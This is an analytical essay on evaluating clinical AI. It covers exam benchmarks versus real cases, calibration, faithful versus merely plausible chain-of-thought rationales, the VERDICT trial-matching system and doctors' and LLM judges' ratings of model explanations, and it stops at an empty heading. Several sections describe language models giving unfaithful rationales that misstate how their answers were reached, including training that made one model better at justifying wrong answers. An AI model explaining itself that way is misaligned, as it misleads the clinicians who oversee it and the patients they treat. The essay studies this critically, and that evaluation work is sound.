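*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a high score on a medical exam is not enough evidence, even if results are what count. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Examiners have spent decades refining licensing exams for human candidates, but that is no reason to think the same questions measure clinical ability in a language model.

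Alaa and colleagues checked this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and, for each one, found ten cases in the records of a large academic hospital whose notes mentioned the same drug or diagnosis in the doctor's assessment and plan. The table gives the results for three of the seven models they reported. The last column is not in their paper but follows from the other three.

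| Model | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right, if exam question right | Real cases right, if exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |

Exam scores did not predict which model would do best on real cases. Of the seven models, PMY MedLlama scored highest on the exam, but Llama 3, which scored second lowest, did best on the hospital's patients. Across all seven, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero.

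Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on an exam question predicts little about similar patients, because models did only slightly better on those patients than on real cases overall. This comparison understates the link, since the overall figure includes the same patients. It is fairer to compare them with patients matched to questions the model got wrong. By that measure, GPT-4 still showed almost no difference, but PMY MedLlama did about five times as well on patients matched to questions it got right. An exam may therefore give some idea of which topics a model handles well, even though it is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a hospital.

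All of these models are now out of date, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Matching cases by a shared drug or diagnosis is also rough. But some of the reasons for the gap are unrelated to the models' age. Exam questions list the possible answers and include only the details needed to choose between them, while real notes are full of irrelevant information and come with no list of options.

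Zhang, Jeong, Ghassemi and colleagues go further in a 2026 position paper, *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*. They would use benchmarks only to find promising systems, and require studies in clinical practice to justify using them. They write that many systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores have helped patients.

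### Testing the model or the team

Even a test on thousands of real cases may measure only whether the system's answers are right. A more demanding test measures whether clinicians make better decisions when they have access to the system.

Models can do very well on the easier test. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues that compared a model with several hundred physicians in five reasoning experiments. The study also compared the model's second opinions on real emergency patients with those of doctors. The model matched or beat the physicians at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty, though these results don't establish what a doctor would do with such an opinion.

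Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. Given a complete description written by doctors, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. People who used them got it right 34% of the time, which was no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues traced the fall in stages:

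- When patients wrote the questions instead of doctors, accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.
- When the model had to work through a conversation instead of a single message, it fell to 64%.
- When the users made the final decision, it fell to 34%.

A better benchmark, with realistic questions and conversations, could have revealed the first 31 points of that fall. The last 30 appear only when researchers measure what people decide. The fall would probably be smaller at each stage for clinicians than it was for the public, and Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not generalise. But health workers don't automatically benefit from a model either. In a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues also describe, a language model led health workers to rethink their diagnoses and choice of tests, and they viewed the notes written with its help more favourably, but they got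 no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

Most advocates of judging AI by its results want a more demanding test than checking the program alone. Babic and colleagues ask how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users". London wants trials that compare the system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Durán and Jongsma's indicators, by contrast, mostly concern the program.

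Trials of clinicians working with the AI can also test whether its rationales improve their decisions, as researchers have begun to do. On this view, a rationale that improves decisions is worth showing even if it does not reflect how the AI reached its answer, and the developer should remove one that makes decisions worse, however highly experts rate it.

However, few products have met this standard, so a hospital that rejects explanations in favour of tested results may find that nobody has done the tests. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices reached the American market by a route that requires developers to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. Genin and Grote, in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, found that most studies of medical AI used old data and took place outside the clinic.

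### The patient at hand

A system that is right about most patients can still give the wrong advice for the one a doctor is treating. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 patients in a test have recently bled inside the skull, like the GP's patient in the apixaban case, and the system gives the wrong advice to all 50. Those errors lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

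Drug trials have the same weakness. London points out that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials, and that doctors already adjust for age and other illnesses without firm evidence. The best way to address this weakness is to test in more detail. Kelly proposes that developers report results separately for relevant groups of patients and check each system's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens. Suppose a system estimates a 10% risk of stroke for each of 100 patients, and 10 of them have one. For another 100 patients it estimates a 40% risk, and 60 have one. The gaps between the estimated and actual rates are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points. A doctor who knows that the system's higher estimates are too low can adjust for that.

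Testing a system on separate groups of patients helps when the groups are large. Kelly admits that combining several characteristics can leave too few patients to analyse, and a 77-year-old with a new irregular heartbeat and a ten-day-old haematoma belongs to a very small group. No test will cover every combination, so someone still has to recognise that this patient is unusual. A list of the records the system received might help the GP do that more than an account of its reasoning would. If the discharge letter is missing from the list, the GP knows that the system's test results don't apply to this patient.

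### Other hospitals and later years

A good result in one hospital may not hold in another. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) identifies one reason results may not transfer. Some systems do well partly by using clues that clinicians have left in the record. A program that predicts serious infection might, for example, rate a patient's risk as higher if a doctor has just ordered a blood culture. It would score well in a test but be of little use for patients whom no doctor yet suspects of having an infection, for whom a warning would matter most.

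Kelly proposes that the hospital recheck accuracy, calibration and results for each group once a year, and again whenever the developer updates the model or the mix of patients changes. A significant decline would lead to recalibration, an investigation or suspension. The system should also assign lower confidence to unfamiliar cases, so that it can pass them to a person. However, many of these measures have no agreed threshold for what counts as a decline, and Kelly designed the scheme for systems that predict categories. For language models, Kelly cites only emerging evidence that they can report their own uncertainty.

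Monitoring also detects a problem only after it has affected some patients. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that explanations are the main protection against losing control of medical AI, and that clinical validation alone cannot prevent this. An explanation could give an earlier warning. If the infection program highlighted the blood culture, an alert doctor could notice the problem as early as the first patient. But an unfaithful rationale that named fever and a fast pulse instead would make the program look safer than it was.

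### Consent and liability

Patients have a right to take part in decisions about their care, and Holm thinks validating a system is not enough to respect that right. In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes defer to a well-tested system, but thinks shared decisions require something more.

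Durán and Jongsma think the real danger to patients' autonomy is a system that offers only one option. If the system instead ranks several treatments and the doctor explains the risks and benefits of each, the patient can choose according to her own values without understanding the algorithm. This works when there is independent evidence about the treatments. But if the only reason to prefer a double mastectomy to a smaller operation is that the system recommends it, the doctor can honestly offer only the system's track record, and a patient could reasonably want more before agreeing to the surgery.

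Existing explanations may not give her much more. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who wrote the 2023 article.) A heat map or a list of influential variables might satisfy an engineer without giving a patient the information she needs.

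If doctors can't understand a system's advice, it may seem unfair to hold them liable for following it. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand. The comparison is imperfect, because a scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, while an AI system may produce the interpretation itself. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* concludes that people sometimes overestimate the issues around liability, but that the prospect of it does change how doctors behave. It recommends that systems let doctors reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output.

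Babic and colleagues make one exception to judging clinical AI by tested results. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses an AI system's predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one, the patients who miss out deserve reasons, and a good average result doesn't give them any. Here Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model, with rules that everyone can inspect in advance, rather than add an explanation to an opaque one. They would accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness.

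## The case for requiring rationales that determine the decision

Babic and colleagues ask for inspectable rules only in special cases such as rationing dialysis. Other researchers want a similar requirement for clinical AI in general. They think clinicians should rely on a rationale only if it determines the decision, meaning that different reasons would have led to different advice. A good argument for the advice isn't enough for them, because they want the rationale to report what produced it.

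### Plausible and faithful explanations

This view starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. To show why it matters, they imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying reasons and assumes that they produced the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it would make the judge suspicious.

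Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. For the apixaban rationale, they would mean roughly the following:

- Each step matters to the answer. If the stroke score were zero instead of three, the advice should change.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else, such as the GP having named apixaban in the question.
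- The rationale is complete, so it includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of logic and medicine.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other criteria, since a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 that covered medical AI, 14 relied on the chain of thought to show how the model reached its answers.

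Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather measure the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and must fail to match what the model does on some inputs. Researchers can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method of explanation, and finding one does little to help a hospital decide whether the method is good enough to use.

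Faithfulness seems to vary with the task and the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. On average they did, but they helped more with a diabetes dataset than with moral dilemmas. About 7% of explanations from frontier models misled every model making predictions, compared with about 15% of those from two small models.

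In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using models simple enough to serve as their own explanations when the stakes are high. If a separate explanation matches the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which one.

London assumed that requiring such rationales would reduce accuracy. Rudin replies that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or a test result, simple models often do as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions by much more.

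Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers had described attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of a text, as inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on whether it explains a model's answers. Rudin's solution is also limited, because a model that consists of a short list of weighted factors can't process the text of a discharge letter.

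### Why unusual patients matter most

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares an unfaithful model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but will fail when the right answer depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing.

Suppose a supervisor asks this student to explain a correct diagnosis of delirium. If the student says "she's old and suddenly confused", the supervisor can see which patients the student will misdiagnose. But if the student has learned that good answers mention the heart tracing, and says it was normal without having considered it, the supervisor will assume the student takes tracings into account. The supervisor will then have no warning that the student will also diagnose delirium in a patient whose confusion comes from a heart problem.

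A model that uses one rule to answer and another to explain its answer creates the same problem. For typical patients the two rules give the same answer, so the mismatch does no harm, and a test of typical patients won't reveal it. The rules give different answers for the patients Bolla and colleagues worry about most, those with rare presentations, several illnesses at once or other features that benchmarks seldom include. Explanations that are faithful for 90% of patients might be unfaithful for most of the unusual ones. Clinicians therefore need to know how faithful the explanations are for patients like theirs. This is harder to establish than average faithfulness, which Bolla and colleagues and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) have begun to measure in medical models.

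A faithful and complete rationale would also help clinicians add facts that the model lacks. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and leaves judges to take it into account themselves, but many judges may not know this. A transparent model would show them that this factor was missing. Similarly, the doctor whose patient takes amlodipine could see whether the AI had already allowed for the drug.

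### How VERDICT ties the rationale to the decision

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model handles the text, but a logic program makes the decision.

Suppose a fictional trial of a new anticoagulant accepts people with atrial fibrillation who are at least 65, have adequate kidney function and have not bled inside the skull in the past three months. For the GP's patient, VERDICT would work as follows:

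1. The language model translates the trial's criteria into a formula: *atrial fibrillation AND age ≥ 65 AND adequate kidneys AND NOT recent bleed*.
2. It looks for each condition in the patient's record. It finds her heart rhythm, her age and the bleed, and marks them as observed. If it finds nothing about her kidneys, a policy on missing data either supplies a default value or leaves the condition unresolved.
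3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, compares the formula with the patient's values. The formula rules out a recent bleed and the record contains one, so she is ineligible.
4. A related solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions. Here there is only one, the bleed.
5. The language model puts the decision, evidence, assumptions and pivotal conditions into words. It cannot change the decision.

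If the discharge letter never reached the system, VERDICT might wrongly find her eligible. But its rationale should then list the absence of a bleed as something to confirm, whereas the GP's AI did not indicate that bleeding mattered. In one real example, a 65-year-old man had a suspected clot in the lung, and VERDICT declared him eligible when his record confirmed only that he was old enough. The rationale showed this and listed 12 items to check at his first visit.

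Making the rationale determine the decision did not make VERDICT less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT matched the reference label for 90.2% of 552 pairs of patients and trials, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used a language model alone. The labels came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges, but VERDICT also did best on a second benchmark with human labels.

### Changing the pivotal conditions

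If the pivotal conditions determine the decision, changing them should reverse it. Within the logic this always happens, because the solver chose conditions that would reverse the decision if changed. VERDICT's developers also tested the whole system, including the translation. For patients VERDICT had rejected, they had one language model rewrite the records to remove the stated obstacles and another discard faulty rewrites. They then ran VERDICT again from the start.

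VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3% of cases, compared with 27% to 65% for systems that relied on a language model alone. Asking one of those systems to list what would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 49% to 58%. The test is strict, since a system that truthfully names only one of two obstacles will fail it. But a patient who fixed that obstacle and was still ineligible would have reason to complain about the rationale.

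The size of VERDICT's lead is uncertain. A clinician checked 15 of its rewritten records and found only seven valid. Corrected for such errors, VERDICT's rate was 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 95%. The best competitor's corrected rate was 72.7%, and its interval of 65% to 82% lies entirely within VERDICT's.

### What the clinician preferred

The developers also asked a clinician to compare VERDICT's rationales with those of two other systems, without saying which was which. VERDICT won 13 of 16 comparisons with ZSPM, an existing matcher, and tied 3. It won 11 of 16 comparisons with LLMMatch, a carefully prompted language model, tied 2 and lost 3. These results are encouraging, but they are one person's opinion of 32 pairs of rationales.

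They are also weak evidence of whether the decisions were right. The developers chose the cases so that VERDICT's decision matched the reference label in half of them. The clinician preferred its rationale in 11 of the 16 cases where the decision matched and in 13 of the 16 where it did not. Like other rationales, one that determines the decision can evidently be attractive even when the decision is wrong.

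### Findings that guarantee a prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of findings that guarantees the model's prediction, but would no longer do so if any finding were removed. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) proposes using such explanations to compare a model's reasoning with a clinician's.

Take a toy program that sends patients for urgent review if they have both chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, or if they have a raised troponin level, a blood marker of heart damage. One patient smokes and has chest pain, an abnormal tracing and normal troponin, so the program flags him. To explain why, start with all four findings and try dropping each in turn:

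- Without smoking, the other three findings still guarantee a flag, so drop it.
- Without normal troponin, pain and the tracing still guarantee a flag, so drop it too.
- Without chest pain, a patient with an abnormal tracing might not get a flag, so keep it.
- Without the abnormal tracing, a patient with chest pain might not get one either, so keep that as well.

The explanation is chest pain plus an abnormal tracing. The system will flag anyone with both, whatever their other findings. A heat map or a list of influential factors does not guarantee that the features it shows are enough to produce the flag. A patient who also had raised troponin would have another explanation, because raised troponin is enough on its own.

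Sonna and Grastien applied the method to models that predicted which technology workers had sought mental health treatment. In two of the three models, the most relevant feature for positive predictions was being a US citizen. In the third, it was having medical coverage. These features may be reasonable for predicting who seeks treatment, but they would be bad for deciding who is ill. A clinician about to use the models for diagnosis would see this problem from the explanations.

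The guarantee covers what the model predicts, not how it computes the prediction. It is also much easier to obtain for small models. The models Sonna and Grastien tested had eight to 13 yes-or-no inputs, while a language model reads free text, which can vary in far more ways.

### Training a model to recover its answer

Developers can also train a language model so that its answers can be inferred from its rationales. In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) trained small models on notes from a Canadian telephone health line, where nurses assign callers to one of 12 kinds of care, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department. The model chooses the kind of care, then writes a rationale. During training it gradually switches from explaining the correct answer to explaining its own, as it will have to do in use.

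Hasan, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Reason2Decide-C*, added a further step. The model receives its own rationale without the nurse's note and has to work out which answer the rationale was for. For most of the training, the model tries to minimise this total:

*0.7 × error in the answer + 0.3 × error in the rationale + 0.1 × error in recovering the answer from the rationale*

In the larger of two models, the share of rationales that led back to the model's own answer rose from 45% to 86%, but the model's score for choosing the right kind of care hardly changed (from 59.9 to 60.3).

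Some of the gain probably came from the new model's better reading of rationales rather than from better rationales. When Hasan and colleagues supplied the reference rationales, the earlier model recovered the correct answer from 47% of them and the new model from 83%. A rationale could also pass the test simply by restating the recommendation.

More importantly, the rationales led back to the correct answer only 59% of the time. Since 86% led back to the model's own answer, at least 27% led back to a wrong answer. The training made the model better at justifying its decisions, including the bad ones. The model still chooses its answer before it writes the rationale, so the rationale cannot have produced the answer. Hasan and colleagues therefore do not claim that it reflects the model's internal reasoning.

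### Bad rules, translation errors and judgement

A rationale can faithfully describe a bad rule. If a model rates people with asthma as low risk and its rationale shows this, the rationale is faithful, but the model's advice could be deadly. Defenders reply that people can correct a rule they can see, which is why Caruana and colleagues preferred a simpler model. That works when the mistake is obvious to a clinician. It would not have helped with beta-carotene, where experts could see the reasoning and agreed with it, so systems with faithful rationales still need testing.

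The translation into logic can also go wrong. VERDICT translated 94.3% of 348 audited trial criteria fully correctly. The mistakes included mishandled negations and omitted conditions, and the auditors separately found incomplete age ranges, such as "18 to 65" turned into "at least 18". On the benchmark with human labels, translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions. The developers point out that a reader can trace such an error back to the source text, which is impossible when a language model gives only a decision. They also warn that a formal proof looks authoritative, so reviewers may check the evidence behind it less carefully than they would check ordinary prose.

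The hardest objection to answer is that much clinical judgement is difficult to express as formal rules. Trial matching is a favourable case because the criteria are already written down, but even there they often don't settle whether a patient is eligible. The clinician who reviewed VERDICT's cases initially disagreed with the reference label on 15 of 32. After seeing the arguments for the label, the clinician called 10 of the 15 ambiguous. Most of these involved whether to reject a patient when the record lacks the relevant information or wait for the screening visit.

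Missing information also accounted for 31 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the human labels. Its developers call the policy on missing data a value judgement, because a strict policy would exclude more patients with sparse records, who tend to have less continuous care or worse insurance. But a language model that decides alone makes the same judgement without stating it, and less consistently. Even with an explicit policy applied to each missing item, such systems reached the decision that policy required only 71% to 81% of the time.

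Most clinical decisions have no complete list of criteria to translate. For example, guidelines disagree on how long to wait before restarting an anticoagulant after a bleed inside the skull. A solver could apply any of the recommended waiting times without error, but the GP needed help choosing between them for a 77-year-old who might have a stroke in the meantime.

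## Whether expert ratings of rationales track correct answers

A clinician who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right may still be able to judge its reasons. This helps only if good reasons accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Several research teams have asked doctors to rate language models' rationales, and the results give a rough idea of how much a reader can infer from a rationale.

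### Flaws as a warning of errors

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, found early evidence that expert ratings of rationales track correct answers. They gave GPT-4 diagnostic questions from American licensing exams without the answer options, so the model had to name the diagnosis itself. It listed the possible diagnoses and then reasoned its way to one. Two internal-medicine doctors read 100 of these rationales and marked false statements and faulty logic. The researchers hid the question, the correct diagnosis and the grade for the model's answer from the doctors, to imitate a doctor who reads a model's account of a patient without examining the patient.

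The doctors found faulty logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. With this kind of prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of all the exam questions correctly. If that rate also held among the 100 rationales, an answer had about a 50% chance of being correct when the doctors found a flaw in its rationale, and about an 89% chance when they found none.

A rationale without flaws would be less reassuring on harder cases. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed only 34% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If flaws distinguished right from wrong answers equally well on these cases, finding none would raise a reader's confidence in the diagnosis only to about 55%.

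These estimates are rough. Savage and colleagues report an average of 0.11 errors per rationale for right answers, which seems inconsistent with 18% of those rationales having at least one. The two doctors had also helped to grade the model's answers, so they may have remembered some of them. A doctor can also sometimes tell from the findings in a rationale that the diagnosis is wrong. For example, if a model lists confusion, breathlessness and a rash of tiny spots after a hip operation and concludes that the patient has pneumonia, a doctor who recognises a fat embolism will call the logic faulty. That is useful, but the doctor is diagnosing the patient from the model's summary, which works only if the summary includes the findings that matter.

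Asking the models to reason the way medical schools teach did not make their answers more accurate. GPT-4 did about as well when asked to think step by step (76%) as when asked to work through a list of possible diagnoses (78%). The older GPT-3.5 scored 46% with step-by-step reasoning and 38% with the list.

### Results from newer models

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on predicting which patients would die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days. Five clinicians reviewed the reasoning behind 100 predictions and ticked any errors on a checklist. Only 39 of the predictions were right. In 60 of the 61 wrong ones, the model predicted a death or readmission that did not happen.

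Flaws in a rationale again suggested that the prediction was wrong. The clinicians found factual inconsistencies, such as a disease that the patient did not have, in 28% of the false alarms and in none of the correct predictions. But the absence of flaws was little evidence that a prediction was right. The clinicians faulted at most 27 of the 60 false alarms, and fewer if any rationale had more than one type of error, so they found nothing wrong with the reasoning in at least 33. About half of all the rationales they did not fault led to a wrong prediction.

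The clinicians' scores were also high for a set of mostly wrong predictions. Average scores for "reasoning and completeness" ranged from 3.9 to 4.6 out of 5 across the four tasks. Scores did not follow accuracy from task to task either. The models predicted readmission better from discharge summaries than from tables of test results and vital signs, but the clinicians rated the reasoning from the summaries lower for accuracy and safety (2.8, compared with 3.6 for the tables).

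Some of this mismatch is expected. A model that estimated a high risk of death may have reasoned well even if the patient survives. Ratings should track correct answers more closely in diagnosis, because the patient either has the disease or does not.

As models improve, exam questions yield too few wrong answers to study how ratings of rationales relate to correctness. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave 12 configurations of recent models the exams that Spain uses to select doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists for specialist training. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.2, missed only 44 of 839 questions. The researchers pooled 253 wrong answers from four configurations and had language models label each with a main cause of failure. For 238 right answers, the language models looked for false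 statements and signs of unfaithful reasoning. Because the two groups were labelled differently, the audit could not show whether wrong answers had more flaws than right ones. No clinician checked the labels.

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) concentrated on even fewer errors, the seven that DeepSeek R1 made on 100 exam questions. They found that the model tended to reason longer when it was wrong, and that responses under 5,000 characters were usually right. Length might be an easier warning sign to obtain than a rating, because a program can count characters without expert help, but seven errors are too few to establish that length is a reliable sign.

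### Right answers with faulty reasons

The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs a quiz in which readers diagnose patients from images. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 questions from this quiz. GPT-4V got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for doctors without reference material and 95.2% for doctors who could look things up. Doctors then checked the model's description of each image, the medical knowledge it recalled and its reasoning. Of the right answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one of these parts, most often in the description of the image (27.2%).

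Some flaws were more serious than others. In one case the model correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not attribute two skin lesions to the same cause. In another it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar-looking eye condition with a very different cause. A doctor could safely overlook the first mistake, but the second could lead to a wrong diagnosis in another patient.

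These results are compatible with those of Savage and colleagues. Errors in medical knowledge appeared in 8.9% of correct answers and about 12% of all answers, so they must have been more common in wrong answers. Jin's raters may have found more flaws in correct answers partly because they could see the image and the official explanation.

Rationales can be much worse than this when the model is bad at the task. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify heart attacks in 928 images of electrocardiograms (ECGs). GPT-4o was right 66% of the time and Gemini 30%. Always answering "no heart attack" would have been right 74% of the time, because only about a quarter of the recordings came from patients having one.

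Two doctors reviewed 40 of GPT-4o's explanations and 37 of Gemini's. They judged 57.5% of GPT-4o's and 54.1% of Gemini's to be completely incorrect. Lee and colleagues had chosen the cases so that about half the answers were right, so these percentages don't measure how common bad explanations are overall. But some right answers did come with completely incorrect explanations. Only 20 of GPT-4o's 40 answers were wrong, while 23 of its explanations were completely incorrect, so at least three of those belonged to right answers. Only two explanations were fully correct, which means at least 18 of the 20 right answers came with an explanation that was at least partly wrong.

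Gemini's explanations were fully correct far more often than GPT-4o's (32% against 5%), although it was right less than half as often across the full set of recordings. A hospital that chose between the two on the quality of their explanations would have picked the one that diagnosed a heart attack in almost everyone. The most accurate system in the study was ECG Buddy, a specialised program that was right 97% of the time. It gives risk scores and no written argument, so a comparison of rationales would have left it out. (Its maker is among the authors' affiliations.)

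### Which answers doctors rate, and what they know

A study can't show whether ratings track correct answers if experts rate only the rationales for correct predictions. In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet predict whether 390 patients on antidepressants would recover within 12 weeks. A psychiatrist and two trainees then rated the model's rationales, but only for the 256 cases it had predicted correctly. They gave these rationales good average scores, from 3.6 out of 5 for human likeness to 4.3 for medical correctness.

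Nobody knows how the experts would have scored the 134 rationales for wrong predictions. If those had also averaged 4.3 for correctness, a doctor could not use a high score to judge whether to believe a prediction. An average of 2 would have made the scores very useful for that. Park and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the wrong predictions probably inflated the scores. The model was only modestly accurate. Predicting that nobody would recover would have been right for 248 patients, only eight fewer than the model, though it would have missed every patient who did recover.

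Knowing the right answer also affects how raters judge a rationale. Someone who knows that a patient survived will look for the mistake in an argument that the patient was likely to die, and may find one they would otherwise have missed. Such ratings can help developers find faults, but they probably overstate how well a doctor could spot them while treating the patient. The clinicians in *ClinicRealm* saw the true outcomes and still found nothing wrong with the rationales for more than half of the false alarms.

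| Study | Answers right | Rationales that doctors rated | Did the doctors know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | 78% | 100, for right and wrong answers | No |
| Jin and colleagues | 82% | All 207 | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | 66% and 30% | 77, about half for right answers | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues | 66% | 256, all for right answers | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | 39% of those rated | 100, for right and wrong answers | Yes |

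A GP has the patient's record but not the right answer. Only Savage and colleagues report withholding the answer from raters, but they also withheld the case. Their raters therefore could not have noticed if a rationale left out an important finding, just as a cardiologist who reads only the apixaban rationale could not.

### Agreement between raters

A rating can't track right answers well if it depends heavily on who gives it. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

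*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge each call 90% of rationales sound. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of rationales, with both calling 81% sound and 1% unsound. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. The judge would be poor at finding the rationales that the doctor thinks are unsound, despite the 85% agreement.

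Doctors agree only moderately with one another about AI rationales. When Jin and colleagues collected a second set of ratings for 34 cases, kappa was 0.47 for image descriptions, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Zhu and colleagues report values from 0.26 to 0.79 for a version of kappa for several raters, but they also say that each of their five clinicians rated 20 of the 100 cases, so it is unclear which cases the clinicians had in common. In the depression study, the psychiatrist gave the rationales an average of 3.4 for consistency with the prediction, while one of the trainees gave them 4.9.

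Some of this disagreement reflects skill. Jin and colleagues found that, among nine doctors from different specialties, those who did better on the quiz tended to find flaws in the model's right answers more often (rank correlation 0.92). A non-specialist's approval is therefore weaker evidence than a specialist's, and non-specialists are the most likely to need the AI's advice.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges in place of doctors. Where the studies compared the judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially by task. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is because it doesn't correct for chance.

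In *Reliability without Validity*, the audit that Jiang and colleagues cite, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement for 21 judges on three general, non-clinical tests. The gap of 33 to 41 percentage points comes from only one of these tests, MT-Bench, in which people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench.

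On MT-Bench, the best judge had a raw agreement of 0.85 with people but a kappa of 0.51, and chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To do so, the judge and the people would have had to agree by chance 69% of the time, which is implausible if the labels are evenly spread, as Norman and colleagues say. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so ties may explain much of the rest. Subtracting 33 to 41 points from the agreement reported for a medical judge would therefore be a mistake.

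The choice of judge matters more. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, did so 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Evidence that older judges are unreliable may therefore not apply to new ones. But a judge can do well on one test and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

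An AI judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues ran it, but the order of the answers consistently biased its choices. When they showed it every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often.

### Omissions and critical items

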